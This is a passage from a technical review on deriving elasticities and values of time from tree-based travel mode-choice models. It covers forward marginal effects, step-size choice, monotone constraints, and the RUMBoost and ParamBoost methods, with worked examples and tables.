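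According to the abstract, a 10% rise in travel cost lowers the predicted probability of taking the bus by 0.66% in the forest and 0.34% in XGBoost. A 10% cut in travel time raises the probability of taking the metro by 0.16% in the forest and 0.42% in XGBoost. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are relative changes or percentage points, and the two readings give very different elasticities. The table shows the elasticities under each reading. For percentage points, the base is each mode's share of the surveyed trips (23.2% for the bus and 1.8% for the metro).

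| Elasticity | Model | If relative changes | If percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus use with respect to cost | Forest | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| Bus use with respect to cost | XGBoost | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Metro use with respect to time | Forest | −0.02 | −0.9 |
| Metro use with respect to time | XGBoost | −0.04 | −2.3 |

If the figures are relative changes, they imply that travellers hardly respond to anything. If they are percentage points, the bus elasticities are moderate, but the two models' metro elasticities differ by a factor of more than two, and the data include only 79 metro trips.

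Neither reading gives a true elasticity, because the models' ten inputs include only one travel time and one travel cost per trip, described as those of the trip the person made. Raising that cost by 10% makes the trip resemble one by a more expensive mode, such as an auto-rickshaw, so the forest lowers the bus probability even though the bus has not become more expensive relative to other modes. This problem, which Hillel corrected in the Mobidrive data, also affects the response to travel time.

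The Bengaluru MNL is not a reliable benchmark either. Its coefficients of −0.083 per minute and −0.017 per rupee give a value of time of about 290 rupees an hour. The average household income in the data is 7,730 rupees. Even if that figure is monthly, it equals the value of only about 26 hours of travel time.

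## Computing the response to a realistic change

Some of the infinite and undefined values of time in these comparisons came from changing an input too little. An analyst can avoid this without retraining the model by computing its response to a change a planner might make, such as five more minutes or a 10% higher fare.

### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues define the forward marginal effect as the difference between two predictions for the same person:

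FME = f(x + h, c) − f(x, c)

Here x is the input of interest, h is the step, and c is the person's other inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues do not divide by h, so the result is the whole response to a change of h, for example a fall of 10 percentage points for five more minutes. Its average over everyone is the change in the predicted market share.

They prefer this difference to a derivative even for smooth models, because people read a derivative as the effect of a change of one unit or more. In the MNL example with a 20-minute trip, the derivative is −2.28 percentage points per minute. Multiplying it by ten implies that ten more minutes would lower the probability of taking the bus by 22.8 points, but the model predicts a drop of 18.5 points, from 0.35 to 0.165.

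The same formula covers changes in several inputs at once, such as a new express bus that saves five minutes and costs 50 cents more. For a categorical input, the analyst switches each person to a chosen category and leaves out anyone already in it.

Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) demonstrate *fmeffects*, an R package for these calculations, on a random forest fit to 731 days of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Raising the temperature by 5 °C increases predicted rentals by 307 a day on average. Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points adds 108. Making both changes together adds 414, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so on average the two changes do not reinforce or offset each other. Switching the 710 dry days to rain lowers predicted rentals by 803.

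### Choosing the step

Scholbeck and colleagues recommend basing the step size on the question or on a natural unit. If neither is available, they suggest one unit of the recorded data or a measure of spread, such as a standard deviation. With a tree ensemble, the analyst also has to consider how far apart the jumps in the predictions are.

Suppose the true probability of taking the bus falls by 2 points for every extra minute, and an ensemble has learned this step function:

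| Bus time (minutes) | Up to 12 | 12–15 | 15–17 | 17–19 | 19–22 | 22–26 | Over 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The rise at 17 minutes is noise. Five travellers, alike except for their bus times, then have these forward marginal effects, in percentage points:

| Bus time now | 1 more minute | 2 more minutes | 5 more minutes |
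|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 min | 0 | −8 | −17 |
| 13.5 min | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| 16.5 min | +3 | +3 | −5 |
| 19.5 min | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 21.5 min | −7 | −7 | −15 |
| Average | −0.8 | −4.2 | −10.0 |
| Average per minute | −0.8 | −2.1 | −2.0 |

With a one-minute step, no individual result is near the true −2, and the average depends on which travellers are close to a cut. If the traveller at 19.5 minutes had reported 18.5, the average would be −2.4 instead of −0.8.

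The two-minute average of −2.1 per minute looks accurate, but the same change in one answer would move it to −2.9. The computed response still has the wrong sign for one traveller and is zero for another.

The five-minute step gives every traveller an effect with the right sign, and its average would move only from −2.0 to −2.3. It can be used to estimate how five more minutes would change ridership, but not to rank travellers by sensitivity, because their results range from −5 to −17 when the true effect is −10 for all of them. It also does not show how they would respond to the first minute alone.

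The bike-rental forest shows a similar pattern. With a step of 1 °C, the average effect is 58 rentals and the standard deviation across days is 165. With a step of 5 °C, the average is 61 rentals per degree and the standard deviation is 122 per degree. The average is nearly the same for both steps, but the results for single days vary less with the larger step. However, the 5 °C calculation leaves out some of the hottest days.

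The analyst can compute the average effect per unit for several step sizes and look for a range in which it stays about the same. If it keeps changing, they should report the response to the planned change and not convert it into a rate per minute.

Inputs with few distinct values need particular care. In the boosted model of the Michigan survey, one more minute of waiting lowers transit's share by 2.1 points, while a two-minute cut raises it by only 0.8 points per minute. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System* attributes the difference to a non-linear response, but the size of the change tested may also contribute. If the model splits at 4 minutes and the software sends ties to the right, the model treats a wait raised from 3 to 4 minutes as 5 minutes. The one-minute figure would then come mostly from people whose waits the model treated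 as two minutes longer. Moving each person to the next wait in the survey, from 3 to 5 minutes or from 5 to 8, avoids this problem.

### Whether one number can summarise the change

A forward marginal effect leaves out what happens between the two predictions. If ten more minutes lower the probability by 20 points, a reader may assume that five minutes would lower it by 10. Scholbeck and colleagues propose a non-linearity measure to check this:

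NLM = 1 − ∫(f − line)² / ∫(f − mean)²

Both integrals run along the path from the old input values to the new ones. The line joins the two predictions, and the mean is the average prediction along the path. The measure works like R². A value of 1 means the prediction changes in a straight line, and a value below 0 means the line fits the predictions along the path worse than their mean does. Scholbeck and colleagues treat effects with values below 0 as clearly non-linear, and in their examples they require at least 0.9 before calling an effect approximately linear.

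A step function with one jump cannot reach 0.9. Its highest score is 0.67, when the jump is halfway along the path. Two equal, evenly placed jumps give 0.83, and three give 0.91. If the prediction does not change along the path, the measure is undefined (0/0).

For the five travellers and the five-minute step, the values are 0.57, −0.09, 0.36, 0.67 and 0.12, although the true response is a straight line. A low value for a tree ensemble can therefore come from coarse steps in its predictions or from travellers who respond unevenly. In the bike-rental example, the average for the joint change in temperature and humidity is 0.36. Dividing the forest's effects is therefore not a reliable way to get the response to a smaller change, but the average doesn't establish that real cyclists respond to the weather in a non-linear way.

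### Keeping the changed inputs within the data

A larger step takes more observations beyond the last cut, where the prediction is flat. Löwe and colleagues exclude any observation for which a changed input falls outside the range in the training data. For the five-degree rise, this rule excludes 48 of the 731 days. With the humidity change and a 5 mph drop in wind speed added, it excludes 117.

Because of the exclusion, steps of different sizes give averages over different people, and the average for a large fare rise leaves out those who already pay the most. An analyst should report how many observations remain and, when comparing steps, use only the people who stay in range for all of them.

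This check looks at each input separately, so it misses unusual combinations. In the earlier example, a 2 km trip for $4 passes because both values occur in the survey, even though they never occur together. Changing related inputs together can keep the new case realistic. For example, heavier traffic would raise both driving times and bus times.

### Effects for subgroups and market segments

When people respond differently to a change, the average effect may not describe any of them. Scholbeck and colleagues compute each person's forward marginal effect, then fit a decision tree that predicts these effects from the inputs. Each leaf is a subgroup with similar responses, and the average within it is a conditional average marginal effect.

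In the bike-rental forest, the tree splits at about 16 °C. Warming by five degrees raises predicted rentals by an average of 728 on cooler days and lowers them by 196 on warmer days. The overall average increase of 307 combines these opposite effects. The standard deviation of the effects falls from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 within the two groups.

Löwe and colleagues warn that subgroups found this way can vary a lot with the data. Scholbeck and colleagues repeated the search on 500 random subsamples of wine-quality data and found the same split every time, but their model was a support vector machine, whose predictions are smooth.

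Analysts can also choose the segments in advance. *Modeling Heterogeneity* divides the Michigan respondents by current travel mode and averages the effects within each group. It excludes out-of-range observations, so it estimates the effect of one more transfer only from trips with zero or one transfer. The table gives the boosted model's effects on the probability of switching to the new transit service, in percentage points, and the arc elasticity for a 10% longer trip. The last two columns divide the transfer and pickup effects by the effect of one more minute.

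| Current mode | One more transfer | One more pickup | One more minute of travel | Travel time elasticity | Transfer, in minutes | Pickup, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −8.7 | −8.0 | −2.9 | −1.62 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Walking | −2.4 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −1.93 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cycling | −2.7 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −2.88 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Bus | −8.2 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −1.07 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | −5.3 | −4.2 | −2.6 | −1.44 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

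The differences between modes resemble those in the partial dependence plots, but drivers' penalty for a transfer is 3.0 minutes instead of 4.7 because each trip starts from its own current values.

Cyclists have the largest elasticity but one of the smallest effects per minute. They chose the new service only 13% of the time, so a small fall in percentage points is a large relative fall. A planner estimating how many passengers a slower service would lose should use the effects in percentage points.

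The segment figures are less certain than the overall ones. The cyclist segment has about 670 choices from fewer than 100 people, and only some of those choices included a transfer to remove. The paper gives no standard errors. For walkers, adding a transfer lowers the probability by 2.4 percentage points and removing one raises it by 5.1, so their estimated penalty ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 minutes, depending on the direction of the change.

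### Recovering a slope from a forest

Some calculations, such as a value of time for a small time saving, need a slope. One way to get it is to use the forest to find similar people. A forest's prediction for a traveller is a weighted average of the training outcomes, with larger weights on people who often share a leaf with the traveller. *Local Linear Forests* (Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2018) uses these weights to fit a linear regression around each traveller instead of taking the average. Before choosing each split, it also removes the linear trend from the outcomes in the group being split, so the trees do not use up splits on a pattern that the final regression can capture.

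The regression produces both a prediction and a slope. A ridge penalty, which pulls the slopes towards zero, makes the predictions more stable. Suppose the forest gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to groups of people with trips of 17, 20 and 23 minutes, and their bus shares are 0.46, 0.40 and 0.34. For a 20-minute trip, the prediction is 0.40 and the unpenalised slope is −2 points per minute. A penalty of λ changes the slope to −9/(4.5 + λ) points per minute, so λ = 4.5 halves it to −1, but the prediction stays at 0.40 whatever the penalty. An analyst who tunes λ for predictive accuracy, as Friedberg and colleagues do, could therefore pick a value that badly understates the response.

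They tested the predictions in 18 simulated settings, and local linear forests had lower errors than ordinary forests in 17. They left testing the slopes to future work. *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) also found that local linear forests were generally less biased than ordinary ones, but that study estimates the effect of crossing an eligibility cutoff.

Another approach is to fit a new model with a linear regression in every leaf, an idea that Friedberg and colleagues trace to a 1992 paper by Karalič. Each leaf then has its own slope, but the slopes in small leaves are noisy, and the prediction still jumps where two leaves meet. The slopes leave out these jumps, but the change in prediction over a finite step includes any that the step crosses.

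The analyst can instead keep the fitted ensemble and smooth its predictions. *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (2023) proposes this for any fitted regression, including trees, to estimate the average slope over a population. The method replaces the prediction at 20 minutes with a weighted average of predictions at nearby times, which changes smoothly as the trip gets longer. For the step function in the worked example, with weights from a normal curve, the slope at 20 minutes depends on how widely the weights spread:

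| Standard deviation of the weights | Slope at 20 minutes (points per minute) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | −0.9 |
| 1 minute | −2.3 |
| 3 minutes | −2.0 |

The width therefore matters in the same way as the step size in a forward marginal effect.

Other papers combine smoothing with forest weights. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) fits a second forest to the first model's predictions, uses its weights to fit a quadratic curve around each observation, and takes the curve's slope. *Forest Guided Smoothing* (2021) replaces the forest's irregular weights with a smooth kernel of matching width. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) grows a new forest whose splits favour polynomial fits in the direction of interest, and cautions that derivatives are hard to estimate, especially with many inputs. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025)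 uses simple finite differences with a separate step size for each input, but only as a stage in training a better forest.

None of the mode-choice studies described so far used these methods to compute elasticities or values of time. Until someone tests them on simulated choices like those of Martín-Baos and colleagues, a finite step is easier to justify because its size is easy to interpret.

### Uncertainty

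Scholbeck and colleagues compute a confidence interval for an average effect as the average plus or minus about two standard errors. For the five-degree rise in temperature, this gives 307 ± 46 rentals. The formula treats the fitted forest as fixed, so it measures only how the average would vary with a different set of days. It leaves out the larger question of how much the forest would change if it were trained on other data. For subgroups, it also doesn't account for the search that found them.

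The bootstrap gives a fuller interval. The analyst draws a new sample of respondents with replacement, retrains the ensemble, recomputes the effect, and repeats this a few hundred times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In a survey like Michigan's, the analyst should keep each respondent's seven answers together when resampling, because they are related. Retraining on the same data with different random seeds takes less computation, but it measures only the randomness of the algorithm.

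Friedberg and colleagues avoid retraining by growing the trees in small groups, each group on its own random half of the data. The differences between groups indicate how much a prediction would vary with a new sample. Their intervals are for predictions, not slopes, and can contain the truth less often than intended. In simulations with a strong smooth trend, 95% intervals contained the truth 88 to 97% of the time for ordinary forests and 92 to 99% for local linear forests. In a harder design with interactions and curves, the ranges were 45 to 70% for ordinary forests and 59 to 75% for local linear forests.

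Bias is one reason for such failures. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies, but if every retrained forest flattens the response in the same way, the interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

The choice of algorithm adds uncertainty that neither kind of interval covers. In the Michigan data, the forest and the boosted trees give similar effects for a transfer, −5.1 and −5.3 points, but their effects for a minute of travel time differ by about 60%, at −1.6 and −2.6 points. Both models used the same respondents, though the forest predicted four modes and the boosted model predicted only whether people would switch to transit. Reporting the effect from several models that predict about equally well would show readers how much the estimates vary.

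### When the fitted function is wrong

A forward marginal effect gives the exact change in the model's prediction, but whether people would respond in the same way depends on the model. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 noise-free observations of a known formula. For an input whose true effect over the chosen step was 1, the average forward marginal effect was 0.92. The shortfall came from the fitted model.

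Errors can be much larger when inputs are correlated. In the example with fares and distances, raising the fare by a dollar gives only half the true response of −20 points. Raising the distance by 2 km as well gives the full −20, but that compares two kinds of trip, and the planner wants to change only the fare. Similarly, Löwe and colleagues do not interpret the effect of humidity in their forest as causal, because temperature affects both humidity and cycling.

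A larger step cannot correct a wrong sign that the model has learned either. If the XGBoost model for London predicts that some people become more likely to drive when driving takes longer, the response computed with a ten-minute step will still show that increase. Preventing this requires a constraint during training.

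## Building sign and shape into the trees

A monotone constraint is a training rule that prevents the fitted function from rising (or falling) as a given input rises. With this constraint on travel time, a boosted ensemble cannot score the bus higher for being slower. The constraint alone does not guarantee a sensible elasticity, so newer models also restrict which attributes enter which utility and require the fitted curves to be smooth.

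### How the constraint works

Suppose an analyst wants the bus score never to rise as the bus takes longer. When the algorithm considers a split at 22 minutes, it calculates the values of the two resulting leaves and rejects the split if the leaf for longer trips has the higher value. *RUMBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2024) describes a further step for trees with more than one split, in which the algorithm uses the midpoint of the two leaf values as a limit for all the leaves that grow below them.

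If the leaf values are 0.4 for shorter trips and −0.2 for longer ones, the midpoint is 0.1. After any further splits, every leaf for shorter trips must stay at or above 0.1, and every leaf for longer trips must stay at or below it. Without this limit, a split by income might give low-income travellers with short trips a value of −0.3, and their score would rise to −0.2 if the bus slowed from 21 minutes to 23. If no tree's output rises with travel time, their sum doesn't either, so the whole ensemble obeys the rule.

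The midpoint limit is stricter than necessary. It forbids a value of −0.3 for low-income travellers with short trips, even when this would do no harm because those with long trips have −0.5. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, proposed two alternatives to the method then used in the boosting library LightGBM. One takes about as long to run, and the other is more accurate but much slower. They also penalised constrained splits, because choosing one for its immediate gain is far from optimal. On a public dataset, their best method lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point, so the choice of method matters little for accuracy.

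*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of loan defaults, reports that XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all enforce monotonicity constraints by restricting splits, and only on numeric inputs, since categories have no natural order. An analyst who wants more transfers to lower the bus score must therefore enter transfers as a number, not as the categories "none", "one" and "two".

The case for using such trees in choice modelling predates most of the mode-choice studies described so far. In *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017) argued that choice modellers would not use a model that broke basic economic rules, such as the rule that a higher price should not make a normal good more popular. A logit modeller can check this from the sign of a coefficient, and monotone trees offer a similar guarantee. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker noted that nobody had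 yet combined monotone trees with estimates of uncertainty, or with preferences that depend on the circumstances of the trip. They left monotone constraints out of their own model of bicycle commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area, deferring them to later work.

### Why the wrong sign can survive

The constraint applies to scores, while planners need the response of probabilities. With several alternatives, the two can move in opposite directions. If sᵢ is the score of alternative i, the logarithm of its softmax probability is

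ln Pᵢ = sᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to an input x and multiplying by Pᵢ gives

∂Pᵢ/∂x = Pᵢ (sᵢ′ − Σⱼ Pⱼ sⱼ′)

where sᵢ′ is the slope of the score. The sum is the average slope of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. An alternative therefore gains probability whenever its score falls more slowly than this average.

Let x be the bus fare, and suppose a traveller takes the bus with probability 0.3 and drives with probability 0.7. The bus score has a slope of −0.1 in x and the car score a slope of −0.5, so both fall as the fare rises, as the constraint requires. The average slope is 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.38, so the bus probability rises at a rate of 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.38) = 0.084 per unit of fare. A one-unit fare increase raises the bus probability from 0.30 to 0.39.

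An ordinary ensemble can produce these slopes because the score for the car may depend on any column, including the bus fare. The usual setting makes this worse because it applies one constraint per input to the trees of every alternative, so the car score can fall but not rise when the bus fare rises. With only two alternatives, the analyst can avoid the problem by fitting a single score for the difference between them.

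With more alternatives, the solution is to let the bus fare enter only the bus score. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, recommend this for the same reason, citing work from 2019. The car's slope is then zero, and the formula reduces to

∂P_bus/∂x = P_bus (1 − P_bus) s_bus′

This is the MNL's marginal effect with the coefficient β replaced by the slope of the score. In the example it equals 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.021, so the sign is right. But the restriction also brings back the MNL's independence of irrelevant alternatives, so making the bus more expensive raises the probabilities of driving and walking by the same percentage.

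### The right sign and the wrong size

A function that is flat everywhere satisfies any monotone constraint. Suppose equal numbers of travellers face fares of $1, $2 and $3, and 30%, 35% and 40% of them take the bus, perhaps because the more expensive services are faster. The unconstrained fit implies that higher fares attract passengers. The best fit that never rises with fare predicts 35% at every fare, so the constraint replaces an elasticity of the wrong sign with one of zero.

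Something like this may have happened in Salvadé and Hillel's London model, which they constrained so that a longer distance could never make a mode more attractive. For public transport, the algorithm added no trees for distance. If people prefer public transport on longer trips after accounting for its travel time, the constraint rules out that pattern, and the closest the model can get is a distance effect of zero.

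A monotone ensemble is still a step function. Its derivative is zero between jumps, so a value of time computed from it can be zero, infinite or undefined. The value of time can no longer be negative if each attribute enters only its own alternative's score.

### RUMBoost: one curve for each attribute

RUMBoost combines these restrictions. Its name stands for random utility models with boosting, and it replaces each coefficient in an MNL with a small ensemble of trees. The utility of alternative i is

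Vᵢ = constantᵢ + Σₖ fᵢₖ(xₖ)

where each fᵢₖ is the sum of all the trees that split on attribute k in the utility of alternative i. Every tree has only one split, so it uses only one attribute, and the trees for the bus see only the bus's attributes and the traveller's characteristics.

As in ordinary boosting, each round adds one tree per alternative. The algorithm searches all the permitted attributes and cut points for the split that lowers the log-loss most. After training, the analyst groups the trees by attribute and adds them up. Suppose the bus utility contains three trees that split on bus time:

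| Bus time | Up to 15 min | 15–22 min | 22–30 min | Over 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits at 15 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Tree that splits at 22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Tree that splits at 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Utility from bus time | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

The last row gives the complete effect of bus time on utility, for everyone and at every value. It shows that slowing the bus from 20 to 25 minutes lowers its utility by 0.25, which reduces a traveller's probability of choosing the bus from 0.35 to 0.30, for example. An ordinary forest can't be read this way, because its effect of bus time depends on all the other inputs.

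Salvadé and Hillel trained the model on the first two years of the London travel diaries that Martín-Baos and colleagues also used, and tested it on the third. In cross-validation, they kept each household's trips together. The model had the same inputs as an MNL with 62 parameters. They forced utility to fall with travel time, cost and distance, and the utility of driving to rise with car ownership and a driving licence. The table gives the log-loss on the test trips and converts it into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the mode the traveller chose. The cross-nested version, which allows for overlap between alternatives, comes from *Beyond i.i.d*, a separate short paper by Salvadé and Hillel.

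| Model | Test log-loss | Typical probability of the chosen mode |
|---|---|---|
| MNL | 0.7085 | 49.2% |
| RUMBoost, steps | 0.6737 | 51.0% |
| RUMBoost, smoothed | 0.6730 | 51.0% |
| RUMBoost, cross-nested | 0.6716 | 51.1% |
| Neural network (one layer) | 0.6667 | 51.3% |
| RUMBoost with personal constants | 0.6626 | 51.6% |
| LightGBM, unconstrained | 0.6537 | 52.0% |

The restricted model therefore keeps a little under two-thirds of LightGBM's advantage over the MNL. The differences are small in absolute terms, since even the best model raises the typical probability by less than three percentage points.

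In the fitted curves, an extra minute of walking or driving matters more on a short trip than on a long one. The curve for bus time is roughly linear, and the one for rail time gets steeper as the trip gets longer. Cycling time has almost no effect between half an hour and an hour, but a strong one beyond that. Utility drops sharply with the first pennies of cost, levels off, and drops again at around £2. The travel-time curves kept their shapes across refits to 100 bootstrap samples, especially where there were many trips. The curves for cycling and rail varied most in scale.

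### Values of time from the smoothed curves

The sums of trees are still step functions, so Salvadé and Hillel replace each one with a smooth curve after training. The curve is made of cubic polynomials that join at points called knots, where their values and slopes match. A 1980 method by Fritsch and Carlson keeps the curve from turning in the wrong direction. An optimiser chooses three to eight knots per attribute and moves them to minimise the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The first and last knots stay at the lowest and highest observed values.

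Smoothing takes 712 seconds, compared with about 6 for one boosting fit of the step version, and leaves the test loss almost unchanged. After smoothing, the value of time is the slope of the time curve divided by the slope of the cost curve, so it depends on the length and cost of the trip. For rail, it is £2 to £5 an hour on trips under 36 minutes and £10 to £20 on trips of 36 minutes to an hour. For driving, it falls as trips get longer and rises as they get more expensive.

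Across the travellers in the data, the values differ greatly from those of earlier models:

| Pounds per hour | Public transport | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear models, same data | 8.73 | 40 |
| RUMBoost, most common value | Below 1 | About 17.50 |

The unconstrained XGBoost model that Martín-Baos and colleagues fitted gave drivers a median value of time of about −£10 an hour, so RUMBoost clearly improves the sign. It is unknown whether RUMBoost also gets the size right. Salvadé and Hillel attribute the difference from the linear models to the non-linear utility, but the most common value for public transport is below £1 an hour, less than an eighth of the linear estimate. A passenger with that value would not pay 10p to save six minutes.

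The cost curves are the weakest part of the calculation. The optimiser gave each curve only three knots, two of them at the ends, so the denominator of every value of time depends heavily on the position of a single knot. Where the cost curve is flat, the value of time is still infinite. Salvadé and Hillel leave these areas out of their plots and cap the rest at £100 an hour. They suggest that the bootstrap could provide confidence intervals, but they don't report any for the values of time.

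### ParamBoost: boosting slopes instead of steps

ParamBoost, which the same two researchers published in April 2026, makes the curves smooth during training. Each leaf adds a term such as a slope or a curvature to the fitted function, whereas an ordinary leaf adds a constant. Earlier trees with a linear regression in each leaf also fit slopes, but their predictions jump where two leaves meet. ParamBoost avoids the jump by measuring the input from the split point.

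Suppose the bus utility falls by 0.05 for each minute of travel, and the next tree splits at 20 minutes, adding a slope of −0.02 below the split and +0.01 above it. ParamBoost multiplies these slopes by (bus time − 20), which is zero at the split, so the utility curve stays continuous. Its slope becomes −0.07 per minute below 20 minutes and −0.04 above. If the tree multiplied the slopes by the bus time itself, it would add −0.4 just below 20 minutes and +0.2 just above, creating a jump of 0.6.

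In general, a leaf adds γ(x − u)ᵈ, where u is the split point and d is 1, 2 or 3. The algorithm calculates γ with the usual boosting formula, using first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to γ instead of the score:

γ = − Σ g (x − u)ᵈ / Σ h (x − u)²ᵈ

Here g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss for each person in the leaf, with respect to that person's score. The constant term must be the same in every leaf, since letting it differ would bring back the steps. To make the slope continuous as well, the algorithm keeps the linear terms the same across leaves. To make the curvature continuous, it lets only the cubic terms differ. If no terms differ between leaves and the model uses only linear terms, the result is an MNL.

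The analyst can constrain a curve's curvature as well as its direction. A convex curve for travel time means that an extra minute reduces utility more on a 10-minute trip than on a three-hour trip. Salvadé and Hillel assumed convexity for London, but the data did not support it for buses and trains, so they required concave curves for those two modes. That constraint is closer to a finding from the same data than to outside knowledge.

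They added the restrictions one after another and recorded the loss:

| Restrictions on the London model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| None: cubic pieces that may jump | 0.6734 |
| + continuous slope and curvature | 0.6749 |
| + each attribute only in its own mode's utility | 0.6744 |
| + monotone | 0.6792 |
| + convex or concave | 0.6757 |

Together, the restrictions raise the loss by only 0.0023. The monotone constraint raises it the most, but the curvature constraint offsets most of that increase, presumably because it prevents overfitting. These figures are not comparable with RUMBoost's because ParamBoost split the data differently.

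On 11 datasets, only one of which concerns travel choices, ParamBoost predicted about as well as or better than six other models whose curves an analyst can inspect, but it trained more slowly than most of them. Its standard errors assume that observations are independent and that errors in different coefficients are unrelated. They are therefore too small when coefficient estimates depend on one another, and they understate the uncertainty further when the data include several trips by the same person.

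### Tastes that vary between people

In RUMBoost and ParamBoost, two people with the same trip have the same value of time, whatever their incomes. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, relax this by making the coefficients depend on the traveller:

Vᵢ = gᵢ₀(z) + Σₘ gᵢₘ(z) xₘ

z stands for the person's characteristics, such as age, income and car ownership, and each g is the output of a boosted ensemble (or a neural network) that uses only those characteristics. The effect of each attribute is linear for any one person, so it has none of the zero-slope stretches that ordinary trees produce between jumps. Unlike a mixed logit, which draws tastes from an assumed distribution, the model can predict the tastes of someone who was not in the survey.

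The model replaces any slope of the wrong sign with zero, which can bring back the infinite values of time. Suppose three travellers all have a time slope of −0.04 per minute, and their cost slopes before the correction are −0.20, −0.10 and +0.01 per pound. The first two have values of time of £12 and £24 an hour. The third has a corrected cost slope of zero, so their value of time is infinite. Salvadé and Hillel report that the constraint pushed some of the slopes towards zero for most individuals.

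They also ran one of the few tests in this line of work where the true values are known, simulating 100,000 choices by 10,000 people among four alternatives. The true slope of every attribute was −1, and the constants depended on four personal characteristics. A version of RUMBoost with constants that vary by person recovered nearly straight lines with slopes close to −1. On 2,000 new people, its average error in the constants was 0.043, compared with 0.112 for a mixed logit that assumed normally distributed constants.

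The simulated choices were mostly random, since the model's loss of 1.344 is close to the 1.386 from giving all four alternatives equal probability. Recovering the slopes was therefore not trivial. But the attributes were independent and had linear effects, so the test does not show whether the method recovers a curved utility, or the ratio of two slopes when time and cost are correlated.

The results on real data are harder to interpret:

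| Log-loss on test data | Swissmetro survey | London diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal constants and slopes, linear attributes | 0.614 | 0.699 |
| Personal slopes only, linear attributes | 0.679 | 0.724 |
| RUMBoost with personal constants | 0.630 | 0.673 |
| RUMBoost without personal characteristics | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| MNL without personal characteristics | 0.854 | 0.841 |

The last two models received no personal characteristics, so the comparison mainly measures how useful those inputs are. The original RUMBoost, which included age, car ownership and similar inputs as separate curves, had already scored 0.6737 in London. The model with personal constants did no better here, although the same design scored 0.6626 in the 2024 paper. The gap between these two runs is as large as many of the differences between models.

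Leakage may have inflated the Swissmetro gains. Salvadé and Hillel say they split the London trips by household but mention no such grouping for Swissmetro, where each respondent made about nine choices. Eight personal characteristics, including income, luggage and type of season ticket, can come close to identifying a respondent.

### Nine choice models and 36 comparisons

In November 2026, Salvadé and Hillel extended the approach to nine types of choice model in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*. They describe any choice model in four parts: the curve for each attribute, the rule that combines the curves into a utility, the formula that turns utilities into probabilities, and the loss. Boosting needs only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the curves, and the chain rule gives these whenever the other parts are differentiable.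 An analyst can therefore replace the softmax with another choice model's probability formula and still learn the curves from data.

The nine models include the MNL, the nested and cross-nested logits, a latent class model (which divides people into groups with different utilities) and a dynamic logit (in which a choice depends on the previous one). For each model, they fitted four kinds of curve: steps, connected straight lines, cubic pieces that may jump where they meet, and cubic pieces that join smoothly. They compared each with a conventional version in which time and cost are linear. This time they kept each respondent's choices together when dividing the data.

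The boosted version had the lower test loss in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was a latent class model with cubic pieces that could jump, and its training was numerically unstable. It put 76% of people in one class, while the other boosted versions put 29 to 36% in that class.

The 36 comparisons are far from independent, because eight of the nine models use the same Swissmetro survey. The ninth uses 889 trips from another Swiss survey, with a test set of about 270. Loss improves by between 0.017 and 0.023 for seven of the Swissmetro models. In the MNL, this raises the typical probability of the chosen mode from 44.4% to 45.3%. The linear versions are also easy to beat, since logit modellers often use the logarithm of time or a similar transformation. Salvadé and Hillel acknowledge that the datasets are simple and that some of the models are artificial, such as one that treats train,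 Swissmetro and car as ordered categories.

For elasticities, the comparison between the kinds of curve is more informative. These are the losses for the MNL on Swissmetro:

| Curve for time and cost | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (RUMBoost) | 0.7250 | 0.7911 | 0.066 |
| Connected straight lines | 0.7430 | 0.7924 | 0.049 |
| Cubic pieces that may jump | 0.7247 | 0.7909 | 0.066 |
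| Smooth cubic pieces | 0.7529 | 0.7924 | 0.040 |
| One straight line (ordinary MNL) | 0.7917 | 0.8119 | 0.020 |

The smooth curves overfit less than the other boosted curves in seven of the nine models. In the MNL, all four kinds of curve have test losses within 0.002 of each other, even though one has a slope of zero almost everywhere and another has a slope at every point. As with the staircase of a hundred steps, the test loss cannot show which slopes are right. The analyst chooses smooth curves because it is reasonable to assume people respond smoothly, and the value of time depends on that assumption.

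Smoothing helped most in the model with ordered categories, which had no monotone or convex constraints. There the smooth curves had the lowest loss (0.8432, against 0.8536 for the step functions). In a model of the choice between only train and car, the smooth curves had the highest loss of the four.

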